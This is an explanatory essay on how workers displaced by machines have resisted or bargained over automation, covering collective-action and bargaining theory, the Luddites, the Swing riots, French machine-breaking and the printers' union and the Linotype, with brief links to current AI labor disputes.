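# Workers who lose from automation as a force for restraint, from the Luddites to the Hollywood AI contracts

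## Why some workers can resist a machine and others cannot

Automation, the use of machines to do work that people did before, usually makes goods cheaper and societies richer, but it also usually makes some workers poorer. Displacement is the loss of jobs, pay or bargaining power when a machine takes over a group's tasks. Workers who face it have sometimes organized to fight the machine. The best known are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. In 1960, dockworkers on the US West Coast instead let employers mechanize the ports in return for money and job guarantees. Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023, partly over generative AI, software that produces text, images and video.

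AI now threatens a much wider range of occupations. Whether the workers who lose from it could slow it down depends on what gives workers leverage over a machine and what they tend to do with that leverage.

### What a displaced worker loses

A skilled worker who loses a job to a machine also loses much of the value of the skill. *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997), by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, compares such workers with owners of old equipment. The owners of water-mill sites in industrial Britain stood to lose a lot from the steam engine, but they resisted it fairly little because they could buy steam engines and recover their losses. Workers find it much harder to replace a skill. They build it up over years and learn new skills more slowly as they age, so a new technique can reduce an older worker's lifetime earnings.

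Modern earnings data are consistent with this. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) matched the text of US patents to descriptions of job tasks to identify the occupations each wave of inventions affected. It then tracked individual workers' Social Security earnings from 1978 to 2016, including those of workers who changed employer or occupation. Where the new technology replaced labor, exposed workers' earnings fell, whether they were blue- or white-collar, young or old, with or without a degree. More than half of the average loss came from workers who took a large pay cut when they changed employers.

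When technology helped workers do their jobs, total pay in the affected occupations rose, mostly because employers hired more people. Newcomers also earned more. But the people already in those jobs earned somewhat less, and the losses fell mainly on older, better-paid and white-collar workers, whose expertise was in the previous generation of tools.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, reached a similar conclusion from the skills employers ask for in online job advertisements. They attributed 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change. New openings in the worker's old occupation require skills the worker lacks, so the worker moves to a lower-paying occupation that still uses the old skills.

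These losses fall heavily on a small, identifiable group, while the gains spread thinly over many people. Kogan and colleagues found that technology raised the earnings of other workers in the same industry whose own tasks it did not touch. Because the losses are concentrated, the damage can be hard to see in economy-wide numbers. Mokyr pointed out that nineteenth-century Britain never suffered the lasting rise in unemployment that the Luddites feared, but this did little to help workers in declining trades.

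### Resistance and slow growth

Several economists consider resistance by people who stood to lose from new technology a main reason why it changed so slowly for most of history. Mokyr argues that in a market, these people can decline to buy an invention but cannot stop others from buying it, so they try to move the decision to a guild, a court or a parliament, or into the street.

Krusell and Ríos-Rull's *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996) models this mathematically. In the model, people who profit from the current technology have enough political influence to get its successor prohibited, and the economy stagnates until they are gone. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the historical version "the technology trap" in his book of that name. In an interview with Aviva Investors, *The technology trap* (2019), he said the phrase refers to the long period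 before the Industrial Revolution when ruling classes frequently blocked or banned new technology. Guilds opposed machines that threatened their members, and rulers who feared unrest usually sided with the guilds. As late as the start of the nineteenth century, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and banned the import of new technology, according to *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of Frey's book published by FEPS.

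The idea is now close to orthodox. In the *Press release* (2025) announcing that Mokyr would share that year's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warned that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless societies manage the conflicts it creates. But Mokyr did not think all resistance was harmful. He suggested that a little more of it might have spared the American aircraft industry some wasteful churn after the First World War.

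Guild masters had advantages that most workers lack. They were few and already organized, and the ruler had reason to listen to them.

### Why a shared grievance is not enough

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that thousands of people who each stand to lose a livelihood will not necessarily band together, even if all of them are rational and agree completely on what they want. Whatever a union wins, whether a higher wage or a ban on a machine, goes to everyone in the trade, including those who did nothing to win it. In a large group, a worker can stay at home unnoticed, save the dues and the lost pay, and still benefit if the others succeed.

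Olson thought the problem gets worse as the group grows. Each member's share of the gain shrinks, so it becomes less likely that any one member or handful of members has enough at stake to take on the effort without the rest. It also becomes harder to find everybody and get them to agree. This is why small groups with large stakes organize more readily than large groups with small ones.

Suppose a machine would earn ten firms a combined $500 million a year (G) and cost 10,000 workers a combined $300 million a year (L), or $30,000 each. Suppose too that one worker's full effort, meaning dues, meetings and days on the picket line, raises the chance of keeping the machine out by 1 in 100,000. To that worker, the effort is worth $30,000 divided by 100,000, or 30 cents.

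If the efforts add up, all 10,000 workers raise the chance by ten percentage points, which is worth $3,000 a year to each of them. If the effort costs each worker $200, everyone ends up $2,800 better off when everyone takes part, but each worker does better still by staying at home.

The firms have a much easier time. Each gains $50 million a year from the machine, so a lobbying campaign that raises the machine's chances by one percentage point is worth $500,000 a year to each firm. One firm may well pay for the whole campaign, even though the other nine would benefit without contributing.

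Olson explained the existence of large unions by selective incentives, which are benefits that only contributors receive or penalties that only non-contributors suffer. In the example, a worker will not pay $200 for 30 cents. But if the union also gives its members, and only them, sickness insurance worth $250 a year, joining pays for itself and the union gets $2 million a year to fight with. Olson found real unions that worked roughly like this. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851 and the first large national union to last in Britain, paid its members unemployment, sickness and old-age benefits. American railroad unions offered accident insurance to men whom many commercial insurers would not cover.

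Olson put more weight on compulsion, above all the closed shop, where an employer may hire only union members. The need for it is obvious during a strike, when strikers earn nothing while anyone who crosses the picket line draws a wage, possibly a higher one than before. Olson quoted the nineteenth-century reformer Henry George, who thought that unions almost never raise wages by moral persuasion alone.

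People sometimes act together without any of this. They riot, march and strike out of anger or loyalty, even when they suffer for it. Olson replied that even the state, which can appeal to patriotism, has to collect taxes because it cannot fund itself with donations. That seems right about organizations that have to last for decades, but less convincing about a single season of protest. The theory is therefore a better guide to who can bargain for years than to who will revolt.

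Automation creates a further difficulty for workers because many selective incentives depend on there being jobs. Access to a union hiring hall, for example, is worth nothing once employers stop hiring through it. A union in this position has good reason to bargain early.

### The price of consent

Suppose the workers have solved Olson's problem and can block the machine with probability p. The firms can fight them or offer a buyout, in which workers stop resisting in exchange for payment, pensions or guaranteed employment.

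If the two sides fight, the machine arrives with probability 1 − p, so the workers expect to lose (1 − p)L. If the workers accept a payment T and let the machine in, they lose L − T, so they do better with the deal if T is more than pL. The firms expect to gain (1 − p)G from a fight and G − T from a deal, so they will pay up to pG.

A bargain that both sides prefer to fighting therefore exists whenever pG is greater than pL. The p cancels, and the condition is simply that G exceeds L. With G at $500 million and L at $300 million, the possible prices look like this:

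| Chance of blocking the machine (p) | Least the workers accept, per year | Most the firms pay, per year | Range per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $30 million | $50 million | $3,000 to $5,000 |
| 0.4 | $120 million | $200 million | $12,000 to $20,000 |
| 0.6 | $180 million | $300 million | $18,000 to $30,000 |
| 0.9 | $270 million | $450 million | $27,000 to $45,000 |

More leverage gets the workers a better price but doesn't keep the machine out in any row. At p = 0.4, even the best possible deal leaves each worker $10,000 a year short of full compensation, which is possible only if p is at least 0.6.

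This result suggests that a strong union facing a very profitable machine will get rich from it rather than block it, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that threatened workers will hold a technology back. When L exceeds G, however, the workers could in principle offer wage cuts large enough to make the machine not worth buying.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

This model is too simple to rely on heavily. For one thing, it leaves out the cost of a strike. If a strike would cost the workers $20 million and the firms $50 million, then at p = 0.4 the workers will settle for as little as $100 million and the firms will pay up to $250 million. Strike costs widen the range of deals both sides would accept, and the side that can better afford a stoppage can hold out for a deal closer to the other side's limit.

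Strikes still happen, partly because the two sides disagree about p, the workers' chance of winning. If the workers put it at 0.8 and the firms put it at 0.2, the workers will accept no less than $220 million, even after allowing for what the strike would cost them, and the firms will offer no more than $150 million. Both sides have to learn more before they can agree, and they can do so through a strike, but that is expensive.

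Broken promises are a more serious problem. The firms get the machine now but pay for it over many years, after the workers have lost most of their power to object. Workers who think the payments have only an even chance of continuing need an offer twice as large. At p = 0.4, that means $240 million a year, more than the $200 million an employer who fully intends to pay would offer. Money up front helps, as does a fund outside the employer's control.

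Some workers also want things that money does not replace. Mokyr's examples were safety, job satisfaction and authority over one's own decisions. He also noted that many independent artisans were too proud to submit to factory discipline. If each worker in the example valued the old way of working at another $25,000 a year, the true L would be $550 million and no buyout could succeed.

Mokyr was sceptical about direct compensation in general. He thought it rare because the losers are hard to identify and their losses hard to measure, because the prospect of payment tempts people to exaggerate or to stay in a doomed trade, and because each winner would rather let the others pay. Unlike a vote, a union contract avoids some of these problems, because it comes with a membership list and an employer who can pay. In *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992), an early version of their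 work on vested interests, voters whose skills would lose value can choose policies that stop growth when nobody can trade votes. If that holds in real politics, workers whose power lies in a legislature should be more likely to block a machine outright than workers whose power lies in a strike, who have something they can sell.

The model also covers only the parties to the bargain. Harm to anyone else does not change the price, which matters a great deal if the harm is catastrophic.

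### Organization and position

So far p has had no explanation. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Understanding Class* (2015), distinguished two sources of workers' power that help to explain it. Associational power comes from collective organizations such as unions and political parties, and structural power comes from workers' position in the economy. Olson's theory is about how workers get and keep associational power, but workers can have structural power without being organized.

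Beverly Silver, another sociologist, divided structural power into two kinds, according to a discussion of her work in International Socialism, a British Marxist journal. Workers have marketplace power when their skills are scarce and workplace power when their location lets them disrupt production. A machine that copies a skill makes that skill less scarce, which directly reduces marketplace power. Workplace power can last longer, because the employer usually has to keep the old process running while it introduces the new one.

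Workplace power is greatest at a chokepoint, a place in production where a few workers can stop a much larger flow of goods or income by withdrawing their labor. Ports are the standard example. New Labor Forum's *Global Solidarity on the Docks* (2022) suggests that perhaps no other group in logistics has more structural power than dockworkers. People who are not employees can also use a chokepoint. Danyluk's *Seizing the Means of Circulation* studies Coco Solo, an informal settlement in the middle of Panama's transit economy, whose residents repeatedly set up blockades during a long struggle over housing.

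Control of a chokepoint may not win workers much by itself. In May 2018 around 400,000 Brazilian truck drivers set up more than 750 blockades and effectively shut down the national economy for 11 days. Nowak (2022), in *Do choke points provide workers in logistics with power?*, judged the results meagre. Stopping the flow of goods gets a government's attention, but workers need organization to agree on demands, negotiate them and make sure the other side keeps its word later. Dockworkers also get no benefit from a chokepoint if they will not strike together.

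Wright argued, against the usual assumption, that gains in workers' organized power hurt employers only up to a point. Beyond that point, more organization can start to help employers too, partly because workers with secure jobs accept new technology more willingly. In the example, a union strong enough to promise real cooperation makes G itself larger. If this is right, the best-organized workers may be among the least resistant to automation, provided they get job security first.

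### Outcomes, and what they restrain

When workers organize against a machine, the result can take four forms:

- Blocked: the technology stays out.
- Delayed: it arrives later than it otherwise would.
- Shaped: employers use it under conditions that the workers set.
- Compensated: workers accept it in return for money or job guarantees.

A single dispute can produce more than one of these outcomes. The simple model predicts compensation whenever G exceeds L, and the other outcomes come mostly from the complications. Delay occurs while the two sides cannot agree, and it can itself help workers a great deal. A ten-year delay, for example, removes the threat to a worker who is now 58. Workers who care about how they do the job, or who do not trust a promise of money, have reason to ask for conditions on the machine's use instead of compensation.

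All four outcomes concern a technology that already exists. For AI, deployment restraint limits where or how an existing system may be used, through measures such as rules about AI in film scripts or driverless trucks. Development restraint limits the building of more capable systems, through measures such as a pause on training them or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. People who fear catastrophic risk, the danger that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, often want development restraint. Workers who fear for their jobs can get much of what they need from deployment restraint. A writers' contract may stop a studio from using a chatbot's scripts without stopping the chatbot's maker from training a stronger one.

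## English machine breakers, 1811 to 1832

English textile workers took their grievances to Parliament before they broke machines on a large scale, and had some reason to expect help. When weavers in the west of England rioted over pay in 1726 and 1727, ministers in London complained that employers had needlessly antagonized the men by arresting rioters, and urged both sides to settle. Parliament then approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) contrasted this with the government's attitude from the 1790s onward, when it increasingly took the manufacturers' side.

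Croppers in the woollen industry finished cloth by brushing up its loose fibres and cutting them level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill mechanized the brushing and the shearing frame the cutting, which left very little demand for the croppers' skill. A Tudor statute banned gig mills, and other old laws required weavers to serve an apprenticeship. Croppers and weavers petitioned Parliament to enforce these laws, while the larger manufacturers lobbied for repeal. Parliament took evidence in 1803 and 1806, suspended the woollen statutes while it deliberated, and repealed them in 1809.

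The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made unions illegal, but workers organized anyway. Adrian Randall's *Engines of Mischief* (2006) ranks the croppers' union among the most powerful provincial craft unions of the period, and the cotton weavers ran a petitioning campaign and a strike in 1808. But these unions could not bargain openly, and after 1809 the croppers had no statute left to enforce. Then a trade war with Napoleon and the United States depressed the textile industries, and poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 raised food prices.

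The attacks that followed were named after Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice who had smashed his stocking frame with a hammer after a scolding. Threatening letters signed with his name appeared in three regions, where workers faced different machines and had different demands.

### Nottinghamshire and the stocking frame

The attacks began in the East Midlands in early 1811, against an old type of machine, the hand-worked knitting frame. Framework knitters, mostly in villages, used it to make stockings for merchants called hosiers, who paid them by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames by the week and owed the rent even when they had no work. Piece rates were falling, and outsiders had bought up frames to rent out, which brought more knitters into the trade.

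The knitters also objected to "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a flat piece of knitted cloth and sewn up the back instead of knitted as a tube. The cloth came from wide frames, which had long produced other goods without dispute. But the cloth took little skill to make, so hosiers could give the work to women and apprentices, and the knitters thought shoddy stockings would ruin the trade's reputation. They believed that a charter from Charles II entitled them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

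In the first attacks, knitters in the village of Arnold took the jack-wires out of frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without lasting damage. The hosiers would not compromise, and on 11 March a crowd broke fifty frames there. Two weeks later a public meeting of hosiers condemned the violence but recommended that the trade pay the old prices for properly made stockings. The arrangement held for the summer. When it broke down, the attacks resumed on a larger scale, and in November the hosiers moved their prices closer to what the knitters wanted.

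No agreement lasted, because nobody could enforce one across the whole trade. A hosier who paid the agreed price had to compete with others who ignored it. In effect, the employers also faced Olson's collective action problem. Some established hosiers openly said that those who undercut the agreed price had provoked the workers.

*Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) reports that by February 1812 the Midlands Luddites had destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames in at least 100 attacks. Nottingham's corporation had about £2,000 for rewards but received almost no information. The town clerk, George Coldham, complained that he could hardly find a knitter who did not support the Luddites wholeheartedly.

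### The Frame Breaking Act and Henson's bill

An act of 1788 already punished frame-breaking with up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, but it had proved useless. In February 1812 the government proposed the death penalty. Opponents doubted that this would work any better. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member named Hutchinson said so at the bill's third reading in the Commons, and Earl Grosvenor told the Lords that the law would make cunning men more cunning and that the way to prevent outrages was to reform abuses.

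*The Frame Breaking Act* became law on 20 March 1812 and was due to expire in March 1814. Coldham, who opposed the Luddites, had warned the government against it because his informants said they would stop talking if their evidence could send a man to the gallows. The next Nottinghamshire assizes convicted only five men, all under the 1788 act because their offences came before the new one, and sentenced them to transportation for seven or fourteen years. Randall thinks the new act failed as a tool of prosecution but, together with extra troops, frightened people enough to quieten the region. A replacement, also called *The Frame Breaking Act*, followed in December 1813.

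The knitters then went back to Parliament. Led by Gravener Henson, they formed a United Committee, collected more than 10,000 signatures within days and lobbied for a bill to regulate the hosiery trade. Henson was optimistic for a while, writing that the only opponents were "Dr Smith's Disciples", meaning believers in Adam Smith's free markets. But continuing sporadic violence, including an attempt in April to murder a hosier, helped the employers' case.

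Hansard lists the Framework-knitters Bill in the Commons' business for 21 July. The Commons passed it in a much weaker form, and the Lords rejected it in a single afternoon on 24 July. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reproduces the Earl of Lauderdale's speech against it. Lauderdale objected to any interference in bargains between masters and workmen, and attacked the idea that a minimum wage would benefit workers. Lord Sidmouth said he hoped nobody would bring such a principle before the House again.

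This may have been the knitters' most important defeat. A price list with legal force would have bound the hosiers who undercut the others, which frame-breaking had never done.

### Yorkshire and the shearing frame

The Yorkshire croppers had no comparable hope of a compromise, because the shearing frame threatened to end their trade. William Horsfall installed frames at his mill near Huddersfield in 1807, and William Cartwright and others followed from 1809. When trade slumped, smaller masters who still finished cloth by hand found their costs were much too high, and some reluctantly bought frames themselves.

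From late February 1812, armed parties with blackened faces visited the small workshops around Huddersfield at night and smashed the frames. They could be selective. At one workshop in Honley, the owner had dismantled a recently bought frame out of fear, but the Luddites broke it anyway and left all his hand shears alone. By early April, most of the small masters who had felt obliged to buy frames had either taken them down or lost them.

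The big mills were harder to attack. On 9 April a crowd of perhaps 300 wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, causing about £700 of damage. A few nights later a large force attacked Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Cartwright had expected an attack and had built a breastwork of flagstones at the windows, and soldiers were there every night. The attackers hit the doors with sledgehammers and then axes, under heavy fire, and withdrew when they seemed close to getting in. Two of them, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, neither of whom worked in the woollen trade, died of their wounds.

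After Rawfolds, the croppers could not solve their problem by breaking more frames in small workshops. As long as the large mills kept using frames, the small masters would have to bring them back or lose their business. Some Luddites turned to murder. On 18 April someone shot at Cartwright and missed. At the end of the month, gunmen fatally wounded Horsfall on his way home from Huddersfield market. After that, the Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for weapons.

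### Lancashire and the power loom

Machine breakers in Lancashire and Cheshire targeted the power loom, which had become economic for weaving coarse calico only around 1811. The cotton weavers first tried to negotiate limits on its use, but the manufacturers refused. The unrest that followed mixed attacks on machines with food riots and radical politics. At Stockport on 14 April, a crowd of over 3,000 broke into a steam-powered weaving factory in daylight and destroyed its looms.

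Six days later, at Daniel Burton's mill in Middleton, the defenders killed five people. The crowd came back the next day with armed miners and destroyed Burton's house, and the firm soon announced that it would stop working its looms. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms. The weavers had stopped the looms at two mills, but Randall found no manufacturer who conceded anything on power looms in general.

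By then the government was sending thousands of soldiers to the north and the Midlands. General Maitland had about 7,000 men in and around Manchester, and other commanders had 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. These regular troops alone outnumbered the army Wellington took to fight the French in Spain and Portugal in 1808. With the local militia, the total was perhaps 35,000. Maitland also used spies, night patrols and mass arrests, and some magistrates probably tortured suspects.

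In January 1813 a special court at York had seventeen men hanged, three of them for Horsfall's murder. Horn puts the number of Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813 at more than thirty. Smaller outbreaks of frame-breaking continued in the Midlands until early 1817.

### What would have counted as success

Historians disagree about whether the Luddites failed, partly because they disagree about what the Luddites wanted.

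Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Through the eighteenth century, weavers and miners had wrecked their employers' property in disputes over pay, often with no hostility to the machines. Hobsbawm argued that an employer would hesitate to make an intolerable demand if he might lose his equipment and not just a few weeks' profit. He also noted that a strike could easily collapse in a trade of scattered cottages with no strike fund, whereas a strikebreaker could not work a broken frame. Wrecking was therefore a crude way round the collective action problem that Olson described, since it stopped production without every worker having to join in.

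A letter Coldham wrote in 1814 supports this. The knitters were then striking against a firm whose men mostly owned their frames, so the firm was vulnerable if they stopped work. Most hosiers owned the frames and rented them out, which gave them much more control over their knitters. Coldham thought destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective weapon against these firms.

Hobsbawm measured success by whether workers kept wages and conditions stable while employers tried to push them down. By that measure the East Midlands Luddites did reasonably well for a short time, since they won higher wages and a temporary stop to cut-ups. The measure suits Yorkshire much less well, because a better piece rate was of little use to croppers whose work the mill owners no longer needed. Hobsbawm himself put hostility to labour-saving machines in a separate category.

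E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), saw Luddism as a movement on the edge of revolution, provoked by a government that was imposing free-market economics on people who did not want it. If he was right, success would have meant bringing back the old protections or changing the government. But Thompson also thought that Luddism helped to create a working class that was conscious of itself and could survive a defeat in 1812. Malcolm Thomis, in *The Luddites* (1970), found little connection with radical politics and described machine-breaking as a deliberate, calculated policy. His account suggests judging the Luddites by whether employers gave up the machines or the wage cuts, and few employers did so for long.

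Randall is more convincing than Thomis, who also took the violence as a sign that the workers had weak unions or none. The croppers had a strong union, the knitters could produce a huge petition within days, and whole communities kept silent when the authorities asked for names. In Randall's view, Luddism mixed industrial, radical and revolutionary aims in proportions that changed with place and time. An older kind of bargaining, in which a riot brought employers and magistrates into negotiations, failed because by 1812 too few of them were willing to negotiate.

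The Luddite letters, songs and proclamations that Kevin Binfield collected in *Writings of the Luddites* (2004) differ by region. The Nottinghamshire writers appealed to rights that the government had once recognized, and in one song they ask for the old price for properly made stockings, "established by Custom and Law". The Yorkshire writers were more menacing, and their targets soon shifted from employers to the authorities. This difference fits the legal history rather well, since the Nottinghamshire knitters still thought they had a charter, while the Yorkshire croppers had watched Parliament repeal their statutes. Henson's bill was close to what the Nottinghamshire writers wanted.

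The shearmen of Wiltshire, who did the same job as the croppers, kept machines out for years. In 1802 they burned hayricks, barns and mills until clothiers gave in. According to an 1816 petition that Hobsbawm quotes, Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, but their number was by then growing daily.

Randall's earlier work on the West of England, which Horn draws on, attributes such differences largely to the local community and how it received machines. A 1787 attack in Leicester seems to have discouraged mechanized spinning there for a generation. But the West Country was rapidly losing ground to Yorkshire at the time, though Horn does not say that the lack of machines caused this decline. Still, workers who keep a cheaper process out of their own region cannot stop a rival region from adopting it and taking their customers.

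### The Swing riots

The next great wave of machine-breaking came from farm labourers. In winter they threshed grain with flails to separate it from its husks, and this work provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. From August 1830 labourers across much of England destroyed threshing machines, burned barns and ricks, and demanded higher wages in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing".

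Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties between 1830 and 1832, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. They ask whether the machines caused the unrest, which is hard to establish because there were other possible causes. The harvest was bad, news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium, and in many places landowners had enclosed the commons where labourers used to graze animals. In an article by the American Economic Association, Voth compares the riots to a wildfire and says that, since someone will always throw a match, it is more interesting to ask why the forest was dry.

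Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, usually because someone was selling or letting a farm that had one. They added machines from official surveys of agriculture and matched them all to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with one.

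That comparison could understate the effect of machines on riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or overstate it, because something else may have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects riots only through the number of machines. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with heavy clay soil should therefore have had fewer machines, regardless of how inclined their labourers were to riot. Before 1830, parishes with heavy and light soils had similar levels of unrest, and they were also similar in population density and occupations.

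With controls for region and other characteristics, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing 0.214 by 0.033 gives an estimate of about 6.5 extra riots per machine. The published estimates run from 6.4 to 6.6.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The data contain roughly 600 machines, so at 6.5 riots each they would account for about 3,900 riots, more than the total of about 3,000. A simple regression, without the soil instrument, gives fewer than 0.4 riots per machine, or a little over 200 in all. That is probably too low, because most machines were never advertised. Of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked threshing machines, only 36 had a machine advertised. The true figure probably lies between these two estimates.

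The link between machines and riots seems to have depended heavily on whether there were other jobs nearby. It was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half, presumably because a labourer near a town could leave for other work. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. These comparisons rely on the simple regressions, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

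### Why the threshing machines stayed away

The government put the rising down with troops, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though only nineteen people were executed. The labourers soon lost most of their wage increases. Yet Hobsbawm thought their machine breaking was probably the most effective of all, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. He and George Rudé reached the same verdict in *Captain Swing* (1969), their history of the riots. Horn says the machines stayed scarce in most of southern England for at least a generation.

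There is little statistical evidence on whether the riots slowed the adoption of new technology. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reported in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where riots occurred. The published article does not include that finding, and its data on machines stop in 1830.

If the historians are right, it is odd that poor and mostly unorganized farm labourers did better than the croppers, who had one of the strongest unions in the country. This is probably largely because the threshing machine was not worth much to farmers. Hobsbawm and Rudé found that oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand, so only wheat growers stood to gain. Labour was also plentiful in winter, and farmers helped to pay for poor relief through local taxes, so they bore some of the cost when a machine put their neighbours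 out of work. Caprettini and Voth cite an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the employers' gain from the machine was small, possibly smaller than the workers' loss.

Many farmers and magistrates also sided with the labourers, or at least did not oppose them. The magistrates' clerk at Hindon in Wiltshire reported that farmers whose machines had not yet been destroyed were leaving them in the open for rioters to break. So many magistrates advised farmers to give up their machines that Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, sent the magistrates a sharp circular reminding them that the law protected machines as much as any other property.

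But sympathy cannot fully explain the difference, because the Luddites had plenty of it too. Manufacturers in the Lancashire district of Rossendale passed resolutions against power looms years before weavers smashed them, and many small cloth masters in Wiltshire sided with the shearmen. Competition may matter more. A small master in Yorkshire who took down his shearing frame lost business to Rawfolds mill, whereas a farmer who went back to the flail gave up only a small saving and sold his wheat much as before. So the labourers needed only to persuade many half-willing farmers to do without threshing machines, while the croppers had to defeat a few determined mill owners.

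Timing also helped employers. Hobsbawm noted that they usually brought in new machines when business was good and displaced workers could find other jobs. By the next slump, other workers were running the machines and the displaced workers had lost their leverage. The threshing machine, however, took winter work from men who could find little other work then, and its operators were often women and boys.

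Hobsbawm admitted that nobody can say how much of the delay was due to the labourers and how much to farmers who had never been keen on the machines. He insisted, though, that the labourers had taken the initiative. That seems fair, but because the farmers were reluctant too, the Swing riots are poor evidence that workers can hold back a machine that employers badly want.

### France, and what the state could do

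Horn thinks the state's actions explain much of why English machine breakers lost. Between 1792 and 1815 the government built 155 barracks in industrial districts, and from 1793 to 1820 Parliament passed more than 60 acts against collective action by workers. Manufacturers could invest knowing that soldiers and courts would back them. James Hargreaves, the inventor of the spinning jenny, lost machines to crowds in Lancashire in the 1760s and responded by moving to Nottinghamshire, which was notorious for industrial riots.

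In France the largest wave of machine-breaking came in 1789, as the old government was losing control. Between July and October, crowds in and around Rouen destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those recently bought from England or copied from English models. In Saint-Étienne, a metalworking town, Jacques Sauvade had spent six years developing machinery to make forks and other metal goods. Artisans dismantled it and burned his workshop, and the authorities never punished anyone for the attack. Sauvade eventually moved his fork-making to another part of the country, where it flourished.

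The clearest case is Troyes, where a crowd killed the mayor on 9 September. Posters had accused him of favouring machines and mishandling the food supply. The rioters destroyed only a few machines, but the next day the city's rulers banned mechanized spinning, even though the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Over the following months, several firms quietly dropped their plans to buy English-style machinery, and some moved into hand-weaving. Manufacturers later told the National Assembly that they had stopped investing because rioters so often attacked machines.

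Horn concludes that fear of another uprising led most French textile manufacturers to put off mechanization until Napoleon took power a decade later, and that this helped England get about a generation ahead. Other historians of French industry, including Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, did not think workers' hostility was a serious obstacle. Its effect is hard to isolate because France was also going through revolution and a long war, with shortages of raw materials and skilled labour. The evidence from Troyes is good because the manufacturers gave their reasons at the time, although they were asking for public money and so had some incentive to stress their difficulties.

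Later events in France give Horn's argument some support. Once Napoleon's government had restored control, manufacturers began to mechanize again and very little machine-breaking followed. Between 1816 and 1821, woollen workers in a few southern towns attacked new shearing machines. They broke two, and employers kept installing more.

The English state was as willing to use force against the Swing riots in 1830 as it had been against the Luddites in 1812, but threshing machines stayed out of use in much of the south. Troops could protect a manufacturer like Cartwright, who wanted his machines enough to fortify his mill, but they made much less difference to a farmer who was not sure that a threshing machine was worth having.

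## Printers, miners and musicians bargain over machines, 1890s to 1980s

The croppers had to organize in secret, but by the late 1880s American printers had a legal union that could sign contracts with newspapers. A contract could settle who ran a new machine, for how many hours and at what wage. Over the next century, unions in several trades used contracts to win the new jobs for their members, guarantees for people in the old jobs, or a fee on whatever the machine produced. Their success depended heavily on whether employers could find someone else to do the work.

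### The printers take over the Linotype

In the 1880s printers still set type much as they had in the sixteenth century, by picking up metal letters one at a time. A Linotype operator typed at a keyboard, and the machine cast a full line of type in lead. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, estimated that one operator set as much in an hour as four hand compositors. By January 1904 about 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada. They did the work of about 36,000 hand compositors, allowing for shorter shifts and for machines that ran more than one shift.

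The International Typographical Union decided early not to oppose the Linotype. In 1889, when there were still very few of the machines, it ruled that only trained printers could operate them and that its local unions would set the wage. Most displaced compositors had to master the keyboard or leave the trade, and apprentices learned faster than they did, so the union reserved the new jobs for the compositors by keeping apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903.

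Employers lost money on slow beginners, so the union locals agreed to lower wages during a short training period. Some locals bought or rented machines for their members to practise on. In most cases, the locals also got employers to keep their existing compositors as machine operators.

Many printers still lost their jobs at first. In 15 New York printing offices surveyed in 1895, 293 Linotypes had cut the number of printers from 1,512 to 968. That is fewer than two jobs per machine, but it happened during a depression. Older men who could not work the machine fast enough suffered most. Some moved to small towns that had no Linotypes yet, and others gave up printing. After about 1897, cheaper typesetting led to bigger newspapers and many more books, and the extra work more than made up for the labor the machines saved.

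The printers who stayed did well. In the ten largest American cities, machine operators in 1904 earned about 20 percent more per hour than hand compositors had in 1891. Most worked eight hours a day instead of ten, for roughly the same daily pay or a little more.

Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union's strength for all this. Barnett thought the machine mattered more. Several employers had tried unskilled operators and given up, because a Linotype was expensive to keep and its output depended on the operator's skill. Non-union offices, free to hire anyone, also hired printers, which is good evidence that printers would have got most of the jobs anyway. It is weaker evidence about wages and hours, since non-union publishers had to compete with union terms to attract experienced printers. But even the eight-hour day cost publishers little, because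 they wanted more typesetting capacity in the last few hours before the paper went to press, and the machines made that affordable.

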